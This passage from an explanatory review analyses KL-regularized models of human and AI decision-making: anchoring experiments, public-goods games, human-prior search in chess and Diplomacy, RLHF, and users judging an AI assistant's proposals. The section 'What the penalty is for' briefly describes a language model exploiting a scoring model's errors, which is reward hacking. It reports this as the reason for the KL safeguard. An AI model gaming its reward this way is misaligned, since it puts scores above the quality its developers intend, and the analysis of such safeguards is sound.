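The measured divergence depends heavily on the assumed default. If the default allowed only the trained direction, leaving the route would have an infinite divergence, so the default must give the other directions some probability. The smaller that probability, the larger the divergence for every departure. Walking the route backwards also counts as a large departure, which Lancia and colleagues admit may be unrealistic. They did not test whether the trained route explains people's paths better than another default would, such as heading in the general direction of the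 goal.

Five practice runs are also very few for forming a habit. Under Piray and Daw's learning rule with α at 0.01, following the route five times would raise the default probability of the trained turn at a two-way junction from 50% to only 51%. If people started from the trained route, they probably did so because they remembered it and knew it worked, and then revised it when a shorter route seemed worth the effort.

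## Numerical anchors and public-goods contributions: staying near a starting value

A habit takes many repetitions to form, but a number that people have only just seen can also pull their next answer towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. Then they asked for an exact estimate. According to Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people who saw the number 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. Psychologists call the starting number an *anchor* and its pull on the later judgement *anchoring*. (In research on game-playing programs, an "anchor policy" is any prior policy, whether or not it involves numbers.)

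### The answer as a weighted average

To describe anchoring with the KL model, we can centre the prior policy on the anchor. The actions are now the possible answers x. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve with its centre at the anchor a and a standard deviation of s, and that utility falls with the square of the error:

q(x) ∝ exp( −(x − a)²/(2s²) ) and U(x) = −k(x − m)²

Here m is the answer the person would give from their own knowledge, and k sets how much errors matter. (The person doesn't need to know the truth. If the penalty is k times the squared error, the expected penalty is k(x − m)² plus a constant, where m is the mean of the person's beliefs.) The choice formula multiplies q by exp(U/T):

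p(x) ∝ exp( −(x − a)²/(2s²) − k(x − m)²/T )

The exponent is quadratic in x, so the policy is another bell curve. Its centre is the point where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(x − a)/s² + 2k(x − m)/T = 0

Solving for x gives

x = w a + (1 − w) m, where w = T/(T + 2ks²)

The average answer is therefore a weighted average of the anchor and the person's own estimate. The anchor gets more weight when the temperature T is high, when errors matter little, or when the prior is narrow. If the person's own estimate is 30, the model gives:

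| Temperature | Weight on anchor | Answer, anchor 10 | Answer, anchor 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8ks² | 0.8 | 14 | 58 |
| 2ks² | 0.5 | 20 | 47.5 |
| 0.5ks² | 0.2 | 26 | 37 |

Tversky and Kahneman's results fit this formula. Raising the anchor by 55 points raised the estimate by 20, so the weight on the anchor is 20/55, or 0.36, and the implied estimate without an anchor is 34%. This fit doesn't test the formula, which has two free quantities here and only two results to match.

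A better test is whether the weight on the anchor stays the same for near and far anchors. Teovanović asked 236 students 24 general-knowledge questions, then asked them again with anchors 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% above or below each student's first answer. On average, answers moved towards the anchor by 8%, 19%, 28% and 30% of the first answer, respectively. The weight on the anchor was therefore between 0.4 and 0.5 for the three nearer distances and a little under 0.4 for the farthest. A prior that combines a bell curve around the anchor with a small, even probability across all answers could explain the drop, because a bell curve around a distant anchor gives little probability to the answers a person finds sensible. But each distance had different questions, so the drop may come from the questions.

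### Why would an irrelevant number become the prior?

The formula doesn't explain why a number from a wheel should become the centre of the prior. In policy compression, the best prior is the agent's average behaviour, and Piray and Daw's default is a record of past choices. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had no history of answering "65". Teovanović's students had answered each question shortly before, so their own first answer would have been a natural default, yet they changed 55% of their answers in the direction of the experimenter's number. A modeller who centres the prior on that number is choosing the prior to fit the result it is supposed to explain.

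People may instead take the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a figure is above or below 65 probably has a reason for mentioning 65. Another theory is that the comparison brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. In both cases the anchor changes m, the person's own estimate, rather than a prior over answers. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* similarly groups anchoring with the biases that come from relying too much on initial beliefs.

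What could remove the bias depends on whether the anchor affects m or the prior. If it affects only the prior, the bias disappears as T approaches zero, because the KL agent then answers m wherever the prior is centred. If the anchor has changed m itself, more time and higher rewards may not help.

### Adjusting in small steps

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, test a theory in which the anchor is the starting point of a search. Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025) borrow this model in *Pause before action* and describe the search. A person starts from the anchor and considers a small random change. They accept the new value if it is more plausible given what they know. If it is less plausible, they accept it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value.

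Suppose a person's beliefs form a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 10. Starting from an anchor of 65, the person always accepts a step down to 60. They accept a step back up to 65 only 20% of the time. When they are at 35, they accept a step up to 40 69% of the time, since both values are fairly plausible. After enough steps, the answer is a random draw from the person's beliefs, and the anchor no longer influences it.

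Each step takes time, so the person chooses the number of steps that minimises the expected total loss from time and error. As a simplified illustration, suppose each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, and the person loses one point per step and one point per unit of error. With a starting gap of 35, the first step saves 3.5 points, but the thirteenth would save slightly less than 1, so the person stops after twelve steps and answers about 40. If they lose two points per step instead, they stop after six and answer about 49.

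The theory assumes that people set the number of steps for a type of problem, not for each anchor. In the illustration, twelve steps leave 28% of the gap whether the anchor is near or far, so the average answer is again a weighted average of the anchor and the person's own estimate. The two theories therefore predict much the same average answers, although only the KL model puts a cost on leaving the anchor. Their other predictions are:

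| Change in the task | KL model | Adjustment in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter time limit | Stronger pull, if it raises T | Stronger pull |
| Higher cost of time | No prediction unless it raises T | Stronger pull |
| Higher cost of errors | Weaker pull | Weaker pull |
| Errors cost nothing | Answers follow the prior | No adjustment if time has a cost |
| More time to think | Answers become less scattered | Answers start at the anchor and spread out |

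The last row offers the clearest way to tell the two theories apart. In the KL model, the standard deviation of the answers is s√w. If s is 10, lowering the weight on the anchor from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the standard deviation from 7.1 to 4.5. Under the other theory, a person who takes no steps always answers with the anchor, and as the number of steps grows, the scatter of the answers approaches the scatter of the person's beliefs. To test this, experimenters would need repeated answers from the same person, because the scatter across people also reflects differences in what they know.

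In an older account by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, people adjust from the anchor and stop at the first value that seems plausible. If someone considers anything from 20 to 40 plausible, anchors of 65 and 90 should both lead to an answer of about 40. This account fits the levelling-off in Teovanović's data better than a constant weight does, but it doesn't fit the steady rise before it.

### Waiting for a bus

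Lieder and colleagues tested their theory by asking people to predict when a passenger would catch a bus, given the timetable, ten past departure times and the time the passenger arrived at the stop. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some conditions, participants lost 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each minute of error, or both. With both penalties, another second of thought was worthwhile only if it reduced the error by more than three minutes. After exclusions, the first experiment had 24 participants and gave them no anchor. The second had 43 and began by asking them whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time.

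To measure adjustment, Lieder and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's predictions plotted against the actual departure times. They took the slope as the fraction of the distance from anchor to truth that the person had covered:

| Costs | Adjustment, no anchor given | Adjustment, anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 30% |
| Errors only | 58% | 44% |
| Time only | 20% | 25% |
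| Both | 43% | 32% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors cost more and less when time cost more, as the theory predicts. But they still adjusted by 20% to 25% when time had a cost and errors had none, where the theory predicts no adjustment. Presumably they cared about being right even without a reward.

The slope is a doubtful measure of anchoring, because the actual departure times were partly random. Suppose a bus is equally likely to be on time or 20 minutes late, and nothing indicates which. Someone who sensibly predicts a 10-minute delay every time will overestimate the delay when the bus is on time and underestimate it when the bus is late. The fitted line will be flat, and a researcher using this method would conclude that the person started at 10 and never adjusted. A low slope can therefore come from uncertainty or inattention as well as from an anchor.

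The second experiment allows a more direct measure of the anchor's weight. The low and high anchors were 3 minutes after the first and second scheduled buses, respectively. In the example that Lieder and colleagues give, the buses ran 20 minutes apart. If people had moved only 30% of the way from these anchors toward the same value, their average predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. The actual averages were 12.1 and 10.0 minutes, a difference of about 2 minutes, which implies a weight of about 0.1 on the anchor. The line-fitting method also put the two starting points only 3 minutes apart.

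The experiments thus provide good evidence that people think less when the penalty for time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher, and that a number they are given has a small effect on their predictions. They provide less evidence that the penalties changed the size of that effect. Comparing the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor predictions across the four conditions would test this directly. Lieder and colleagues also note that two levels of each penalty aren't enough to distinguish gradual changes in effort from a switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

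### Time pressure, rewards and ability

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies, with 898 people, of how time affects anchoring. None found that time pressure strengthened it.

The largest study had 368 participants. It used standard questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood tree, and presented each anchor as another participant's answer. One group had at most 7 seconds per question and took 4.2 seconds on average, while the group without a limit took 9.9. Anchoring was strong and about equal in both groups. In another study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and high anchors raised their estimates by about 1,570 km. Time pressure halved their response time but had no significant effect on anchoring. The other two studies used a visual scale and a choice between two answers to allow faster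 responses, but these formats produced weak or no anchoring, so they were poor tests of how time pressure affects it.

These results count against both theories, because both predict a stronger pull when people have less time. Röseler and colleagues concede that they can't rule out adjustment on another time scale, such as within four seconds. Participants also earned nothing for accuracy, so those with plenty of time may not have used it to think. In the river study, participants learned from truthful hints whether the river was longer or shorter than the anchor, and another participant's answer is also some evidence about a tree's height. If participants used these anchors as information, the anchors changed m, and time pressure need not have strengthened their effect.

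Earlier results conflict. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted less after drinking alcohol or while doing a second task. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess after waking in the night did not strengthen anchoring. Among the studies that Röseler and colleagues review, one found that time pressure strengthened anchoring in judgements about the feelings of people in stories, and another found no effect on judgements of prices.

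The effect of rewards is just as unclear. At a constant temperature, a hundredfold increase in the penalty for errors would move the answer in the table above from 47.5 to 30.3, almost eliminating the bias. But anchoring was one of the four biases that barely shrank when Enke and colleagues raised the stakes by that factor. Lieder and colleagues cite work by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson in which rewards did increase adjustment, and their own bus experiments suggest the same, subject to the doubts about the slope.

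If adjustment takes mental effort, people who find it easier to make that effort should adjust more. Teovanović found no direct relationship between anchoring and intelligence, vocabulary or *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to question one's first answer. The correlation between anchoring and scores on a standard reasoning test was 0.03. But among the 37 students who answered at least one of three cognitive-reflection questions correctly, those with higher reasoning scores anchored less (a correlation of −0.51). Teovanović suggests that only reflective people adjust by deliberate effort, but advises caution because the group was small and the three-question test unreliable. Openness to experience was the only personality trait related to anchoring (a correlation of 0.24), which would make sense if people treat anchors as suggestions.

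Shirasuna and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the effect of time on decisions. They showed about 120 people grids of black and white squares and asked whether more than half the squares were black. Some could answer at once, while others had to wait 1 or 2.5 seconds. On the harder grids, accuracy was 67% with no wait, 75% after 1 second and 78% after 2.5 seconds. The longer wait irritated people more.

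In the simulation, a person starts with an estimate near 50% black and adjusts it in small steps. But the experiment did not vary any anchor, and a starting estimate of 50% favours neither answer, so a bias towards it would not show up in people's choices. The grid also stayed visible during the wait, so people may have become more accurate just because they looked at it for longer.

### Small changes in a public-goods game

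A person's own last choice is a more natural starting value than a number from an experimenter. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh study such a case in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, with data that Burton-Chellew, Nax and West published in 2015. Players in groups of four received 40 tokens in each of 20 rounds and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore returned only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player who cared only about their own payoff would contribute nothing.

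Contributions fell over the 20 rounds, but in the great majority of cases a player's expected contribution changed by less than 5 tokens from one round to the next. Increases were about as gradual as decreases, so players weren't just moving slowly towards the selfish choice. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh conclude that players were biased towards their earlier decisions.

Some of this stability may come from how they measured it. They infer a player's policy from the average of all the player's contributions so far. If "expected contribution" also means this average, a player who gives 20 tokens for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth counts as having changed by only 2. The payoffs could also produce small changes without any cost of moving. For example, someone who wants to give as much as the rest of the group will change slowly if the group does.

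### Distance and infinite divergence

As with reaching movements, the KL divergence doesn't depend on how close two actions are. Suppose a player's prior puts a probability of 1/2 on giving 20 tokens and divides the rest equally among the other 40 possible contributions, from 0 to 40. The policies "always give 19" and "always give 0" then both have a divergence of log 80, or 4.38, from the prior. If players give 19 much more often than 0 in practice, the difference must come from either the payoffs or the prior.

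With a finite set of actions, the KL divergence of p from q is finite exactly when q gives positive probability to every action that p uses. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh write that p and q must give positive probability to the same actions, which is stricter than necessary. A player with a uniform prior over 41 actions who always contributes 0 has a divergence of log 41, or 3.71, even though the policy never uses the other 40 actions. If the prior is "always 0" and the policy is uniform, the divergence is infinite.

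Evans, Ardon and Ganesh calculated the divergence of players' inferred policies from three priors: a uniform prior, the player's policy in the previous round, and "always 0". The divergence from the last two was generally infinite. After one round, for instance, the previous policy contains a single number, so giving any other number makes the divergence infinite.

To keep the values finite, they gave a low probability to every action the prior excluded. This probability largely determines the result. Moving from "always 20" to "always 19" gives a divergence of about 6.9 if the prior gives 19 one chance in a thousand, and 13.8 if it gives one chance in a million. They found that the adjusted values still rose very quickly in the early rounds, which would make it difficult to train agents with this cost.

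### A cost that depends on distance

Their proposed replacement, the *Wasserstein cost*, measures the work of moving probability from the prior to the policy. The work for each move is the amount of probability times a cost that depends on the distance. Let M(i, j) be the probability moved from action j to action i. The cost is then the smallest possible value of

Σ M(i, j) |i − j|ⁿ

where the amounts leaving each action j add up to q(j) and the amounts arriving at each action i add up to p(i). With n = 1, cost is proportional to distance, and with n = 2 it is proportional to the square of the distance. If a player changes from always giving 20 to giving 10 half the time, a probability of 0.5 moves 10 tokens. The cost is 5 with n = 1 and 50 with n = 2, while the KL divergence is infinite. A modeller can also use other distances, for example by adding an extra cost for crossing from positive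 to negative actions.

The agent maximises utility minus λ times this cost, where λ is the utility lost per unit of work. If a player has always contributed 20 tokens, contributing d fewer gains 0.6d and, with n = 1, costs λd. The player therefore stays at 20 if λ is above 0.6 and drops to 0 if λ is below 0.6. A cost proportional to distance doesn't produce small changes in this game, because the gain is also proportional to d.

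With n = 2 and λ = 0.06, the player maximises 0.6d − 0.06d². The derivative, 0.6 − 0.12d, is zero at d = 5, so the player withholds 5 tokens and contributes 15. If each contribution becomes the next round's starting value, the player withholds another 5 tokens each round and reaches 0 after four rounds. Real players took longer and often increased their contributions, which this payoff can't explain.

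Under the squared cost, gradual change costs less in total than sudden change. Going from 20 to 0 in one round costs 24, but four moves of 5 cost 1.5 each, or 6 in total. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh list the triangle inequality, which means that a detour never costs less than the direct route, as an advantage of the Wasserstein cost. The inequality holds for n = 1, but the squared cost satisfies it only if one takes the square root.

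### Can a prior encode nearness?

A defender of the KL model can reply that a spread-out prior already accounts for distance. Let C(x) be the cost of moving from the starting value to x, and choose the prior

q(x) ∝ exp( −λC(x)/T )

The choice formula then gives

p(x) ∝ exp( [U(x) − λC(x)]/T )

The KL agent's most likely action is the one with the highest value of U − λC, which is also the action the Wasserstein agent takes from the same starting value. For the squared cost, this prior is a bell curve around the last contribution, like the anchoring prior above. With λ = 0.06 and T = 3, the prior's standard deviation is 5, and the KL agent's contributions centre on about 15, the same as the Wasserstein agent's.

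The KL agent's contributions vary around 15, while the Wasserstein agent gives exactly 15 every time. With a single starting value, the Wasserstein model is therefore the KL model without noise. People's contributions vary, so anyone fitting the Wasserstein model to them would have to add noise from another source.

The two costs differ more when the prior comes from a varied history. If a player has given 0 in half the rounds and 40 in the rest, a prior built from those frequencies gives 20 zero probability, so the KL agent will never choose it. The Wasserstein agent can reach 20 by moving 20 tokens from either value. To let the KL agent choose 20, the modeller has to spread some probability around each past contribution and decide how widely. In the Wasserstein model, the modeller has to make a similar decision about how cost rises with distance.

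Evans, Ardon and Ganesh calculated the costs for policies inferred from the data, but did not fit learning agents with either cost. The Wasserstein values stayed finite and changed smoothly, which makes that cost practical to use but is not evidence that people act as if they incur it. One could test this by using each model to predict a player's next contribution from the earlier ones, with the same payoffs and a prior centred on the same starting value.

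## Diplomacy and language models: artificial agents held near a human policy

The infinite divergences in the public-goods data came from priors built from only a few past choices. A neural network trained on millions of recorded human decisions avoids this problem because it gives every available action some probability. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used such networks as priors for game-playing programs. A program that only imitates human games predicts people's moves well, but in games that require planning it plays worse than the people it imitates. A program that learns by playing against itself can become much stronger than any human, but people find its moves hard to understand and to coordinate with. Jacob and colleagues wanted a program that was both strong and human-like, so they used search to improve on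 the imitation policy, with a penalty for diverging from it.

### Search with a human prior in chess and Go

For chess and Go they used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c q(a) √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the current estimate of how good move a is, q(a) is its probability under the human policy, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The search therefore begins with moves that people often play and returns to those that turn out well. The final policy chooses each move with probability proportional to n(a).

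Earlier work by Grill and colleagues showed that this policy approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty, whose strength rises with c. The penalty has the opposite direction from the one used so far, because it averages log(q/p) under q. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(a) = T q(a) / (m − Q(a))

where the constant m makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, an agent with this penalty takes A 45% of the time at T = 1, compared with 40% under the usual formula, and 81% at T = 0.25, compared with 93%. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction mattered little for their purposes.

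They measured how often each program's favourite move was the one a human had played. The chess priors were *Maia* networks, each trained on players of one rating (stronger players have higher ratings):

| Moves to predict | Imitation alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
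| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate penalty improved prediction in all four cases, and a weak one made it worse. The gains in prediction were small, but the same search made the programs much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy while still predicting people better than it did. The best penalty was weaker for stronger chess players, as one would expect if they plan more and so have a lower temperature.

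### Why cooperation needs a human prior

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so a program can find one without knowing how people play. An equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee in games that require cooperation, because many conventions may work equally well and people use only some of them.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise, and local drivers keep left 90% of the time. Two copies of a program that practise only with each other may settle on keeping right. They then earn 1 with each other but average only 0.1 with local drivers. If the program has the local habit as its prior and the penalty for diverging from it has weight T = 0.25, the only equilibrium is for both copies to keep left more than 99% of the time. At T = 0.1, keeping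 right is an equilibrium again, because the payoff from matching the other copy outweighs the penalty. A human prior can thus lead the copies to the human convention, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's move, and winning without such help is almost impossible. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the orders they reveal.

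Tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously. Jacob and colleagues instead developed *piKL-hedge*, which simulates many rounds of play before each real turn. It considers up to 30 likely actions per player, drawn from the human policy, and a second network estimates how good each outcome would be. In round t, every simulated player uses the policy

p(a) ∝ exp( [ Q(a) + T log q(a) ] / (κ + T) )

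where Q(a) is the average payoff that a would have earned against the others' choices in earlier rounds, and κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. In the limit this becomes q(a) exp(Q(a)/T), the choice formula. With the running example's prior and utilities at T = 1, the probability of A is 45% when κ = 1 and 41% when κ = 0.1, on its way to 40%. If the prior is uniform, the players converge towards a quantal response equilibrium.

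At T = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high against six copies of the imitation policy. At T = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone.

### Diplodocus and its tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, which draws T at random for each simulated player in each round, much as Evans and Ganesh drew temperatures for their simulated firms. The program, *Diplodocus*, therefore plans for opponents that range from near-copies of the human policy to strong planners. It chooses its own orders with a low T, usually 0.0001, so it predicts human-like play from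 the others without imitating their mistakes.

Diplodocus also learned by playing against itself, with the penalty applied throughout. A program that trained against itself without the penalty drifted away from human play during training, even though it started from a human policy.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. A player's score was the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so the average score was one seventh, or 14%.

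| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, T of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, T of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents. With 50 games per program, the standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, and the tournament results alone don't clearly distinguish it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

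### Human-like play in 2025 and 2026

Chess researchers have since improved prediction more through better networks than through search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Maia-3 network predicts 57.1% of human moves without search. The previous best program, Allie, predicted 55.9% with search and 55.7% without. Some of the accuracy that search used to add may therefore have come from regularities in human play that the older priors had missed. Even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, so no program will get close to 100%.

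Search still helps to predict the moves of the very best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) keeps Maia-3 fixed and gives a second network a chess engine's evaluation of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. The second network then adds a correction to the log-probability of each move. This correction takes the place of U/T in the choice formula, but its size comes from data on human moves instead of from a penalty. It reduced prediction error by 22% for players rated above 3000, by 4% between 2800 and 2900, and by less than 1% between 2500 and 2800. The last figure is weak evidence about search, because in that range Carlson had engine evaluations only for the slower games, which made up about 6% of the data.

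Researchers still use the KL penalty in cooperative tasks. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) builds agents that stand in for human partners in the card game Hanabi. In three-player games, agents that only imitated people scored zero 71% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that kept them near the imitation policy cut this to 0.3%.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the method to simulated driving. Their cars earned 1 for reaching a destination and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road, and practised for the equivalent of about 60 years. Among recorded human traffic, cars trained without a human prior caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenarios, compared with 0.7% for cars with a prior learned from 30 minutes of human driving. But the cars with the prior left the road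 more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%. With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, though fewer of them were the car's fault. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, so these tests measure only part of what coordinating with people involves.

### The earlier model as the prior

Developers of language models use the same objective on a larger scale. They first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from these comparisons to score replies, and the language model learns to produce replies with high scores. The training objective is the expected score minus T times the KL divergence from the model before this stage. An action is now a whole reply a to a prompt x. *On-Policy Self-Distillation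 with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the solution is again the choice formula, with the earlier model as q and the score as U. Because the prior is non-uniform, the trained model still favors the same replies as the earlier model among those that are equally good, including paraphrases.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can't raise or lower the earlier model's probability of any reply by more than a factor of exp(1/T). At T = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so a reply that the earlier model gives once in 1,000 times can rise to at most about once in 135.

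Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how well a model's earlier tendencies survive further training. They asked models 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on examples quickly set these stances. One set of examples made a Llama model much more neutral on immigration, and another made it more supportive. Later training on standard human comparisons barely changed the stances. This is weak evidence that the prior held them in place, because the preferred and rejected replies in those data took similar positions, so the training did little to favor one stance over another.

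Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained models to prefer one side. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the Llama model's probability of supporting immigration did not change when training favoured support, and fell by only 0.02 when training favoured opposition. The larger the penalty, the closer stances stayed to where they started, as the formula predicts.

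Two other training methods complicate this explanation. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) rearranges the choice formula to express the score through the policy:

U(x,a) = T log( p(a|x)/q(a|x) ) + T log Z(x)

When people compare two replies to the same prompt, only the difference in scores matters, so the normalising constant Z cancels and developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. This method, DPO, has the same prior built in, yet it changed the models' stances much more, especially towards positions they already favoured. Another method, SimPO, uses no prior and changed them only modestly. How far a model moves thus depends on the training procedure as well as the penalty.

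A persistent prior can also hinder learning. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a small model trained on an arithmetic task with the standard penalty often returned to its initial probability of answering correctly. Weakening the penalty at the critical steps of the answer prevented this.

### What the penalty is for

A person may need time or effort to depart from a habit, but a language model can produce an unusual reply as easily as a typical one, since rare words take no more computation than common ones. During training, developers add a penalty for diverging from the prior policy, and they can change its strength.

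Developers add the penalty mainly because the scores contain mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a model trained on the learned score alone may exploit the scoring model's errors. Suppose the earlier model gives a nonsensical reply one time in a million, and the scoring model rates it 3 points above every other reply. Its probability rises to only 20 in a million at T = 1, but to 77% at T = 0.2. The safeguard works only when the penalty is large compared with the errors, and it can't correct bad replies that were already likely under the earlier model. Developers also want to keep what the earlier model does well, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as staying close to its style.

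The success of such training is therefore not evidence that people incur a KL cost when they decide. The chess results are more relevant to that question, because researchers judge the strength of the penalty there by how well it predicts human moves.

### Accepting or rejecting an assistant's proposal

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use the KL model to describe a person again, this time someone who works with an AI assistant. The assistant proposes a change to a program, text or design, and the user accepts or rejects it. A large change may be an improvement and still be too much work to check. Zhu and colleagues represent this by a prior policy that leans further towards rejection as the change gets bigger:

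log( p(accept)/p(reject) ) = ΔV/T − α g(d)

Here ΔV is how much better the user would find the result, d is the size of the change, g is a function that rises from zero, and α sets how strongly size counts against a proposal. If we write ρ for αT, the right-hand side becomes (ΔV − ρ g(d))/T, so the user is equally likely to accept or reject when the gain in value equals ρ g(d).

The assistant doesn't know ρ and has to learn it from the user's responses. In an example from the paper, g(d) is d², the gain in value equals d, and T = 1. The probability of acceptance for a user with ρ = 0.5, and for a slightly less reluctant one, is then:

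| Size of change | Accepts if ρ = 0.5 | Accepts if ρ = 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 65% | 2 points |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 18% | 35% | 17 points |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

Small changes reveal little because both users treat them alike, and very large ones reveal little because both users nearly always reject them. The first user's response is hardest to predict at size 2, but ρ has a greater effect on responses to slightly larger changes. The most informative size is just above 3, where the first user rejects more than four proposals in five. Zhu and colleagues prove that if g grows without limit and eventually outpaces the gain in value, the user is always more likely to reject a change of the most informative size than to accept it.

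This result averages over both possible responses to the proposal. In the example, a rejection at size 3 multiplies the odds that ρ is 0.5 rather than 0.4 by only 1.3, while a surprising acceptance divides them by 1.9. An assistant that proposes only what the user will probably accept would miss both kinds of evidence.

Zhu and colleagues chose the form of the prior themselves, citing research on people's preference for the status quo. A uniform prior combined with a utility penalty of ρ g(d) for checking the change would produce the same choices. The two explanations predict different behavior when T falls, for example because the user has more time. The gain needed for even odds falls in proportion to T if the prior is fixed, but stays the same if the checking penalty is fixed.

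One study tested an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from the first response. In one simulated task, it had five proposals to guide a user to one of four goals. When large changes were hard to judge, it succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 22% for an assistant that also learned about the user but planned only one proposal ahead. When large changes were easier to judge, it did no better than that assistant. In a second task, with two proposals, it succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 56% for an assistant that planned equally far ahead but ignored what the first response would reveal.

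All the users in these tests were simulated, and they responded according to the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them. The results support the planning method but can't show whether people's reluctance to accept large changes follows the formula. An experiment with programmers could test that by varying the size of a proposed change separately from its benefit.
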